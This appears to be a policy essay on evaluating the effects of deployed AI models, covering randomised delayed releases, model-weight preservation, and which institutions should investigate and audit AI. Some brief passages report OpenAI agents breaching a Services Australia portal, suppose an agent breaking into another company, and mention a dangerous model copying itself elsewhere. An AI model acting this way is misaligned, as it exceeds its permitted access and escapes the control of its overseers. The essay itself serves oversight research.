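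Evaluators should measure these outcomes for several months before the release to establish a baseline. Baselines are essential for comparing regions, which differ from the start, and they make comparisons of random groups more precise. But they can't replace a comparison group. In a randomised trial in Colorado, staff who handled unemployment claims used generative AI to help establish the facts. They liked it, and results were better than in the past, so an agency with only a baseline and a staff survey would probably have bought the tool. But Ho and colleagues report that it saved no time compared with the group that worked without it.

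### Who received which version

Developers can't rely on users' menu choices to know which model each person is using, because a different model may answer. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI explained that this was a safety measure. It may have been a good one, but an evaluator who relied on the menu would have attributed another model's answers to GPT-4o in the conversations that matter most for mental health.

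A credible evaluation has to record which version of the model produced each reply, along with any hidden instructions, memory and safety filters in force at the time. It should also record who was offered the model, because use depends on what the company offers. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Critics replied that free users could not choose it, and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to a newer model.

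### Eight weeks late for 2% of accounts

Suppose a company has 500 million accounts, one per person, and is about to replace its old model with a new one. A lottery picks 2% of the accounts, or 10 million, to keep the old model for another eight weeks. Over those weeks, 12 in every 100,000 people with the new model end up in hospital with some particular problem, compared with 14 in every 100,000 who still have the old one. The estimated effect is

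12 − 14 = −2 per 100,000.

A lottery that delays the new model for a few accounts measures the effect on one person of getting it on time, when nearly everyone else has it too. The comparison has to include every account in the lottery, even those that people stopped using. If the old model drives away its unhappiest users and the evaluator leaves them out, the old model will look safer than it is.

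Assigning the new model to accounts by lottery misses any effect that everyone shares. Suppose the new model advises people to see a doctor more often than the old one does. Doctors get booked up, and everyone waits longer for an appointment, including people who still have the old model and people who have never used a chatbot. Waits are then the same for both groups in the lottery, so the estimated effect on waiting is zero.

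To find shared effects, the company also needs to randomize by region. It sets aside 40 other regions, with 25 million accounts in total, and randomly picks 20 of them in which nobody gets the new model for eight weeks.

| Average days to see a doctor | Before | During the eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that get the model on time | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Regions that get it late | 10 | 11 | +1 |

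The difference-in-differences estimate is 3 − 1 = 2 days. It includes effects on non-users, as long as those effects stay within the region. Its precision depends much more on the number of regions than on the number of people. With only four regions, two of them late, the lottery had only six possible outcomes, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six.

The regions should be places where people mostly work, shop and see doctors locally. If employers everywhere stop hiring because they expect better models, neither lottery will detect it. Eight weeks is also too short for skills to fade or for an industry to reorganise.

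### The effect of having AI at all

Both lotteries compare a new model with an old one. Suppose that without any chatbot, only 10 in every 100,000 people would have gone to hospital.

| | Hospital cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 10 |
| Old model | 14 |
| New model | 12 |

The company could truthfully announce that its new model had reduced the number of cases by two, even though there would still be two more cases among its users than if they had never had a chatbot. Repeatedly assigning users at random to one model or the next would not reveal this, because every participant would have a chatbot.

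People in the delayed group may also switch to a competitor. If a quarter of them switch to a product as safe as the new model, the group's rate falls from 14 to 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 12 = 13.5, and the estimated benefit shrinks from 2 to 1.5. Asking a random sample of both groups what else they use would show how serious the problem is.

Estimating the effect of AI itself requires a different study. Researchers could pay a random half of willing users to give up chatbots for a month, or give free subscriptions to a random half of willing non-users. The results might not hold for people who declined to take part, because the volunteers may be the users least attached to chatbots or the non-users most curious about them. Such trials would also be far too small to detect rare harms.

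### What developers keep and what the law requires

A well-run lottery is of little use if evaluators can't find out what happened to the people in it. If they could link every account in the example to hospital records, the estimate would be −2 with a margin of error of about 0.7. With only 1% of accounts linked, the margin would be about 7.4, so the new model could be much better or much worse than the old one. Access to outside records, such as the registers used in the best studies of past rules, can therefore matter more than the number of users.

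Snapshots are better protected, at least at one company. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also write a report on how people used it. The promise to preserve models covers only the weights, not the rest of a snapshot, and doesn't mention users' logs.

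thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that the promise ends if the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Others think Anthropic may have promised too much. *On model weight preservation* raises the case of a model so dangerous that keeping it would be reckless, because someone might steal it or it might copy itself elsewhere. Isolated offline storage, like the storage of smallpox samples, would reduce that risk, though it would also make the model harder to study.

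OpenAI has made no comparable promise about GPT-4o, the model at issue in several lawsuits over deaths. The company planned to withdraw the oldest dated version of GPT-4o from its developer API on 23 October 2026. It could withdraw the model without deleting it, but QbitAI reports that OpenAI had not responded to requests to promise not to delete it.

Storing a model costs little, but keeping it available to the public is expensive, and Anthropic says that this cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to programmers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not extend this commitment to other models. Evaluators need much less access, since they could do most of their work if a developer loaded an old model for a few weeks on request.

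In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a progress report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collect some information on what happens after they release a model but generally don't share it, even as totals. They described Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude as an early example to build on. Companies worry about privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits, and there is no agreed format for such reports.

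The law does little to fill the gap. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, Article 19 will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, which is too short for a study that follows people for a year. The AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Those rules require developers to document their models, but not to keep a working copy of each version or to delay a release for any users.

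US federal agencies have wider duties than AI companies do. Ho and colleagues argue that existing law already requires the agencies to carry out evaluations. A 1993 law requires agencies to compare their results with goals set beforehand, and the Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to publish evaluation plans. Purchasing rules let them test what they buy. White House memos also require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, although a later administration could withdraw the memos.

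Agencies have mostly left AI out of their evaluations. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI systems in 2024 that affected people's rights, including facial recognition and fraud detection, but its evaluation plan for 2025 doesn't mention AI. Ho and colleagues want agencies to assume that every high-impact AI system needs evaluating unless they can show otherwise. That would help with the benefits tool, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that people use at home.

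### Fixing the analysis and publishing the result

With hundreds of millions of users and dozens of outcomes, an evaluator can always find something. If a model has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Evaluators should publish a plan before seeing any results, naming one or two main outcomes, the groups to compare and the size of effect that would matter. Social scientists adopted this practice after many of their published findings failed to hold up when others repeated the studies, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators can learn from their experience. Evaluators can still look for surprises in the rest of the data, as long as they label any they find as leads for the next study.

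A public plan also makes it obvious when results don't appear, but this works only if the evaluator has the right to publish. Ho and colleagues describe a leading US law school that nearly signed an AI product contract banning any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. Ho and colleagues propose making such clauses unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Current federal guidance protects an agency's right to share test results internally, which is much narrower than a right to publish them.

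### Privacy, cost and the ethics of waiting

The main comparison links chatbot accounts to hospital records, but it doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. The company can send a national statistics office a list of accounts showing only who was late and how much each person used the chatbot. The health service sends its records separately. The office matches the two, deletes the names and releases only totals, so the company never sees medical records and the health service never learns who uses a chatbot.

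Some people would still object, and they should be able to refuse. Evaluators need to ask for consent before the lottery, because if they ask afterwards, the new model may affect who agrees and make the groups no longer comparable. Matching will also fail for accounts without a real name. Investigating individual cases requires conversations, but keeping those for years creates a risk of leaks. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample and any conversation that someone reports as harmful.

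The commercial cost is smaller than it might seem. In the example, about 4% of accounts wait for eight weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue from those accounts by 10%, the company loses

0.043 × 0.10 × 8/52 ≈ 0.07% of a year's revenue.

Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, according to Todd, so the loss would be around $43 million, or more if impatient customers left for good. Technology companies already accept costs like this when they run routine experiments on details as small as the colour of a button. Ho and colleagues find it curious that the same companies often release AI based on internal tests and success stories.

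Making people wait for something that may help them is harder to justify. But nobody in the delayed group loses anything they already have, and companies often release products in stages anyway, so a lottery only changes who waits. Before the release, nobody knows whether the new model is better for people, and if it turns out to be harmful, the delay will have protected those who waited. Evaluators should also specify in the plan, in advance, what result would end the delay early.

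This argument fails when the company has good reason to think that an update prevents serious harm. If the company delayed an update for 10 million people, about 15,000 of them would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, at OpenAI's estimated rate. Withholding an update that improves the replies they get would be wrong, so the company should give such fixes to everyone at once. If it can't reach everyone on the same day, it could still learn something by choosing at random who gets the fix first.

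### Frequent updates and open weights

If developers release another update before the eight weeks are over, they can run a separate lottery for each update. If each of two updates is delayed for 2% of accounts, 0.04% of accounts (200,000 of the 500 million) would get both late, and evaluators could estimate the effect of each update separately. They could also estimate how the updates work together, though less precisely. A company could group a month's worth of minor changes and delay them together in one lottery, but evaluators then wouldn't know which change mattered.

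The company may have replaced the model again by the time the results come out. The results would still show whether the company's predictions were accurate. If a developer had wrongly predicted "no effect on psychiatric emergencies" for three models in a row, its prediction for the fourth would deserve less trust.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't delay them for a random 2% of people or see who is using them. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks their use. Hospitals, employers and companies that run these models for customers can still use lotteries to decide which of their own users get access first. These lotteries would miss people who run a model on their own computers, probably including many who want to avoid attention. Evaluators do benefit from being able to keep an exact copy of an open-weight model and rerun it years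 later without asking the developer.

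## Who should carry out the evaluation

No organisation could run the delayed release alone, because only the developer can hold a lottery among its users and only health services have the hospital records. Someone also has to compare the lottery results with those records and publish the findings, even if they embarrass the developer.

Six kinds of organisation could take charge. The table gives a rough rating of each.

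| | Access to evidence | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel | Secure funding | Duty to answer findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Strong on the model, weaker on its effects | None | Only over its own staff | While the company wants the work | None |
| Regulator | Good, if it asks | Mixed | Weak on its own rules | Strong | Reviews are often cut first | Can act on them itself |
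| Investigation board | Good | Strong on single events | Strong | Strong, if the law provides it | Depends on who created it | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Audit office or legislature's researchers | Good for agencies, poor for companies | Strong on public programmes | Strong | Mostly over agencies | Fairly secure | Agencies often must reply |
| Academics | Whatever the company or the law allows | Strong on causal methods | Strong, unless the company controls access | None of their own | Short grants | None |
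| Private auditors | Set by contract | Growing but scarce | Weak if the client chooses and pays | None of their own | Fees | Only if the law requires it |

### What developers publish about themselves

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that outsiders' evaluations were more detailed than developers' own reports. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and content moderators' working conditions. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

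Part of that gap comes from how the study found its sources. It searched for papers and leaderboards on each topic, so it included an outside source only if that source had evaluated something, while it counted a developer's report even if the report had evaluated nothing. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not whether its methods were sound.

The trend over time is better evidence, because it compares developers with their own earlier reports. Meta published detailed results on bias for its first two Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had already measured these things, so difficulty doesn't explain why they reported less. One employee of a for-profit developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product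 adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only ten people, but this employee's account fits the pattern in the reports.

Outside evaluators can't cover everything that developers leave out. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered the work of labelling data and moderating content, and outside evaluators hardly covered it either, because they would need the company's records. Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular models, mostly American and Chinese ones.

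Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality. So even the high score for outsiders doesn't show that anyone is measuring what AI has changed in the world.

### Regulators with strong powers and their own rules to defend

Regulators can demand evidence that developers would prefer to keep private. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and appoint independent experts to help. It can use these powers to check compliance and to investigate serious risks across the EU. A study of psychiatric admissions among chatbot users might count as investigating such a risk, but a study of whether the act has been worthwhile probably would not.

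Agencies are reluctant to review their own rules, which is a reason to give that second study to someone else. *The Role of Retrospective Analysis and Review in Regulatory Policy* (Lutter, 2012) concluded that key US agencies appeared unable to analyse their own rules, and that Congress might need to create an independent body to do it. Lutter had worked at the White House budget office, as a senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, and as a deputy commissioner at the Food and Drug Administration.

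Lutter gives examples of agencies counting activity or claiming success without measuring results. In 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not evaluated the impact of its own enforcement programme. The agency tracked injury rates, but the data were incomplete and unverified, and the economy could also affect the rates. In the 1990s a reform drive led by Vice President Al Gore claimed that agencies had identified $28 billion a year in reduced regulatory burdens, without making clear what standards, if any, they had used to calculate this figure.

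Lutter names three obstacles to evaluation: agencies are not impartial, they look too narrowly at individual rules, and they do little to make the effects of new rules measurable. An independent body would be more impartial and could study several rules together. It could not make a new rule's effects measurable, because the agency writes the rule and decides whether to record a baseline. The case for an independent body is also weaker where good data exist, because regulators with such data can evaluate their own rules, as the road safety agency NHTSA has done.

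### Academics inside Meta

For the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics study Facebook and Instagram with its own researchers. Together they ran an experiment that no outsider could have run alone. With users' consent, they randomly changed what tens of thousands of people saw for three months and compared their survey answers.

Meta accepted several safeguards that gave the academics better terms than METR got from OpenAI. Meta did not pay the academics, who registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text of the main papers. The company could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

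The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Science* in 2023, Wagner judged the research trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. Meta's staff handled the raw data and knew far more than the academics about what the company held, and the academics couldn't ask for datasets they didn't know existed.

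A later dispute shows how this can matter even in a randomised trial. One experiment replaced Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that people with the newest-first feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but that their political attitudes did not detectably change. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment, around the election, and found that these changes had reduced untrustworthy news in the usual feed.

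Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of what people see, but only 2% under the emergency changes and 3% in the newest-first feed. The experiment would correctly find that the newest-first feed raises exposure by one percentage point compared with the emergency algorithm, but the same feed would lower exposure by two points compared with the normal algorithm. A reader who used the result to judge whether Facebook's usual algorithm spreads misinformation would reach the wrong conclusion, even though the trial was sound.

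Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. The dispute was about which version of Facebook the comparison group represented, not about the random assignment. A dated log of every change to the algorithm, published with the results, would have let readers judge this. AI developers change their models at least as often, so an academic partner should ask for such a log before agreeing to take part.

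### A legal right to data

The EU has tried to give researchers a legal right to companies' data, so that they don't need the companies' permission. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large.

Researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national regulator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, makes the final decision. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research and show they can keep the data safe. The research must examine either systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or mental health, or whether a platform's measures against those risks work.

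If the regulator approves a researcher's request for data, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for a change, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. Researchers must make their results public free of charge. For data that anyone can see on the platform, researchers follow a simpler procedure and ask the company directly.

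The first very large platforms had to comply with the act from August 2023, but researchers could not use this right to apply for internal data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Platforms have been slow even with public data. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers.

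Under the detailed rules, researchers may request the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a feature. These results could be very valuable for evaluating AI systems after deployment, because platforms have run many randomised trials that they never published. However, researchers can't order a platform to run a new trial, and they have to know enough about an old one to ask for its results.

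Article 40 also leaves out most AI systems. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. It does not cover a model that a bank uses to assess loans or a hospital uses to write notes, however many people the model affects.

### How crash investigators work

Applying to a regulator is too slow when an AI agent has just broken into another company and the logs may soon disappear. The usual model for investigating such incidents is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents and the most serious accidents in other kinds of transport.

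Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 as part of the federal transport bureaucracy and made it fully separate from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. The department's rules or inspectors may have contributed to a crash, so an investigator who reported to the department would have a conflict of interest. The board can't write or enforce rules. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party.

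After a crash, the board sends investigators to secure the evidence, and it can subpoena documents and testimony. Airlines, manufacturers and unions can join an investigation as "parties" and supply engineers who know the equipment. Lawyers and insurers can't represent the parties, and the board writes its analysis without the parties' involvement. This arrangement gives the board access to insiders' knowledge, but it also means that the company that built the aircraft helps gather the facts about it.

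The board identifies a probable cause but does not assign blame or legal liability, and people suing for damages can't use its final report as evidence. That gives a pilot or engineer less reason to hide a mistake. Victims can still sue, but they need other evidence to prove their case.

The board then makes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it, and give reasons if it refuses to carry it out. Companies don't have to reply, but the board publishes how they respond.

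An organization may have to answer a recommendation without having to follow it. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February 2026, four members of the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that a proposed bill would not implement many of the recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology. The House committees took the board's technical advice and published a revised text the next month. The board could not make Congress follow its recommendations, but they were specific enough for anyone to check the bill against them.

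Air crash investigation has limits as a model for evaluating AI. An air crash is obvious, and airliners must carry recorders built to survive one, but a chatbot may slowly harm some of its users without anyone noticing. A crash investigation also works backwards from one event, so it can explain why two aircraft collided but can't estimate how many collisions a rule has prevented.

### The cyber board and attempts to replace it

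The United States briefly had something similar for software. According to DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a 2021 executive order created the board to investigate complex cybersecurity failures and make recommendations based on what it learned. Its part-time members were federal officials and private experts, including technology executives, and it had no subpoena power.

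The board could still criticize a company bluntly. In 2024, after a review in which Microsoft cooperated, it reported that Chinese hackers had got into US officials' email through a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation against US agencies, although the executive order had made that review its first task.

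In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The new administration could disband the board without Congress because an executive order had created it.

A year earlier, Herr (2024) had told a Senate committee that the cyber board, which lasted about three years, was not yet in its final form. Herr pointed out that the first American body for investigating air accidents dated from the 1920s. Air accident investigation therefore took about half a century to become fully independent.

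Several bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 bill would model it closely on the transport board, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Its five members, at most three from one party, could subpoena witnesses and would have their own engineers and forensic experts. They would also look at near misses and gaps in regulation, but would not assign legal fault.

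Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. This excludes harm to chatbot users and perhaps some serious break-ins. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but the prime minister said it did not notify his government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general email inbox. The board might have no authority to investigate this breach, because the portal was not a US government system or part of American infrastructure.

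A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would instead have agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury choose members of an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, alongside outside experts. The board would have useful expertise but would be less independent, because an incident might involve mistakes by the agencies that chose its members.

In November 2026, lawmakers from both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for federal AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Support from both parties matters because a board needs to survive changes of government. A statute would also protect the board better than an executive order protected the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, but not completely. The National Transportation Safety Board was created by statute, and President Trump still removed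 its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

Congress can also investigate, and it has subpoena power. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats signalled in December 2026 that they planned to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Congressional committees can get executives to testify in public, but they are less suited to reading thousands of agent logs, and their interest can end with the next election.

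### Audit offices and legislatures' researchers

National audit offices have the best record of checking the government's work. GAO showed that agencies were ignoring section 610, and New York's Comptroller found potential violations of the hiring law that the city's regulator had missed. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, and its head serves a 15-year term that the president can't cut short. Agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they are doing about GAO's recommendations.

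These powers suit an evaluation of the benefits tool or of a law on AI. They would help much less with a chatbot that people use at home, because audit offices have little access to private companies that don't spend public money.

A legislature's research body could do similar work across many rules. Lutter contrasts the US Congressional Budget Office, which regularly publishes estimates of how dozens of possible changes would affect the deficit, with the White House's annual report on regulation, which mostly repeats agencies' own forecasts. Such a body would be independent of the president, but it would still need the legislature's continued support. Congress stopped funding its own research body for technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

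### Auditors whom companies pay

Private auditors could grow faster than a public body. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to assess their practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover whole companies, including models they use only internally.

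Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, auditors need more confidential information and examine risks across the company. By level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

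Grading audits this way would stop companies from presenting a short check as a thorough one. Under the proposal, conclusions would also expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would help with models that change every few weeks. Several of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows, but they also know where current practice falls short.

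Who pays the evaluators matters a lot. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit.

The best evidence on paying evaluators comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit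 when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A second engineer can also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but there is no equivalent check on an AI auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting developers pick their own auditors, as New York's hiring law allows employers to do.

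Congress is considering compulsory audits. Under a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed organisations would check developers' compliance and judge whether their plans for catastrophic risks are adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that large developers would have to hire an auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. A separate bipartisan bill, introduced in July, also addresses audits, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

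The draft defines a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction. An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report while its chatbot gradually made many users more isolated. Brundage and colleagues include addiction and self-harm among the risks to audit, but an audit would still mainly establish whether a company's claims were true and its practices adequate. Measuring the effect on users requires a comparison group. An auditor could help by confirming that the company ran the lottery honestly and reported every result.

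### The case against outsiders

Outsiders know less than the people who built the system. They can misread a log, overlook a dataset or blame a model for something a safety filter did. Anthropic could search its own records for more incidents like the ones METR was investigating because its staff knew where the records were and how to read them. This is a good reason to involve insiders, as the transport board does with its parties, but not to let them decide which questions to ask or what to publish.

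Leaks are another danger. In 2014 a Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later estimated that this had affected up to 87 million people. Chatbot conversations can be far more intimate than a list of liked pages. Investigators of agent break-ins may also see details that would help someone repeat the attack. Researchers can do most of their work in a secure facility, take away only totals, and let a statistics office match records. These precautions slow research and don't suit investigations that depend on reading particular conversations.

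A third objection is that whoever grants access can capture the evaluator. A researcher who needs a company's data for the next paper has a reason to go easy on the company in this one. Wagner's verdict on Meta and METR's own admissions about its work at OpenAI suggest that this is a problem even when the people involved are honest. The remedy is to take the decision about access away from the company. Article 40 does this for platforms, and the transport board can do it with subpoenas. Staff at public bodies may also go easy on a company if they hope for jobs in the industry.

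### Matching the evaluator to the question

Wiener and Bennear argue that governments should assign each task to an institution whose abilities and incentives suit it. An agency reviewing its own rule, for example, is well suited to cutting that rule's costs but to little else. This principle and the evidence above suggest the following division of labour for AI.

| Question | Who should lead | What they need from others |
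|---|---|---|
| Did a new model help or harm its users? | Academics, with a statistics office matching the records | A lottery and usage data from the developer, and health records |
| What caused a serious incident? | A permanent investigation board | Logs, a working snapshot and engineers from the developer |
| Did the company do what it claimed? | A private auditor that the company did not choose | Standards and a central fund for fees |
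| Did a law on AI change anything? | An audit office or a legislature's research body | A baseline that the regulator recorded in advance |
| How has AI changed jobs across the economy? | Academics and official statisticians | Figures on which employers use AI, and how much |
| How could a rule be simpler or cheaper? | The regulator | Complaints and cost data from companies |

The developer leads none of these evaluations, but nearly all of them depend on its records. It should also keep doing its own studies, because it can find and fix a problem within days, while an outside team may take a year to publish. But a developer's own study can't settle a disputed question about harm, especially when the company is being sued over it.

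The case for putting academics in charge of measuring average effects is fairly strong, because they have already produced good causal studies of platforms and jobs when they could get the data. The case for an investigation board is weaker, because it rests mostly on an analogy with transport, where accidents are easier to see and the equipment changes more slowly. The cyber board's short life shows what can go wrong with a board's legal foundations, but we can't tell much from it about how well a properly established board would work.

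Academics, auditors and investigators all need access, so a legal right to it would probably help more than any single new institution. A government could start by extending something like Article 40 to frontier models, whichever product they run in, and requiring developers to preserve old versions. A regulator could then order a developer to choose by lottery who gets a major release first, if an approved research team had asked for this and the delay for everyone else was safe. Researchers can't get this under Article 40 today, so they have to wait for a developer to volunteer.
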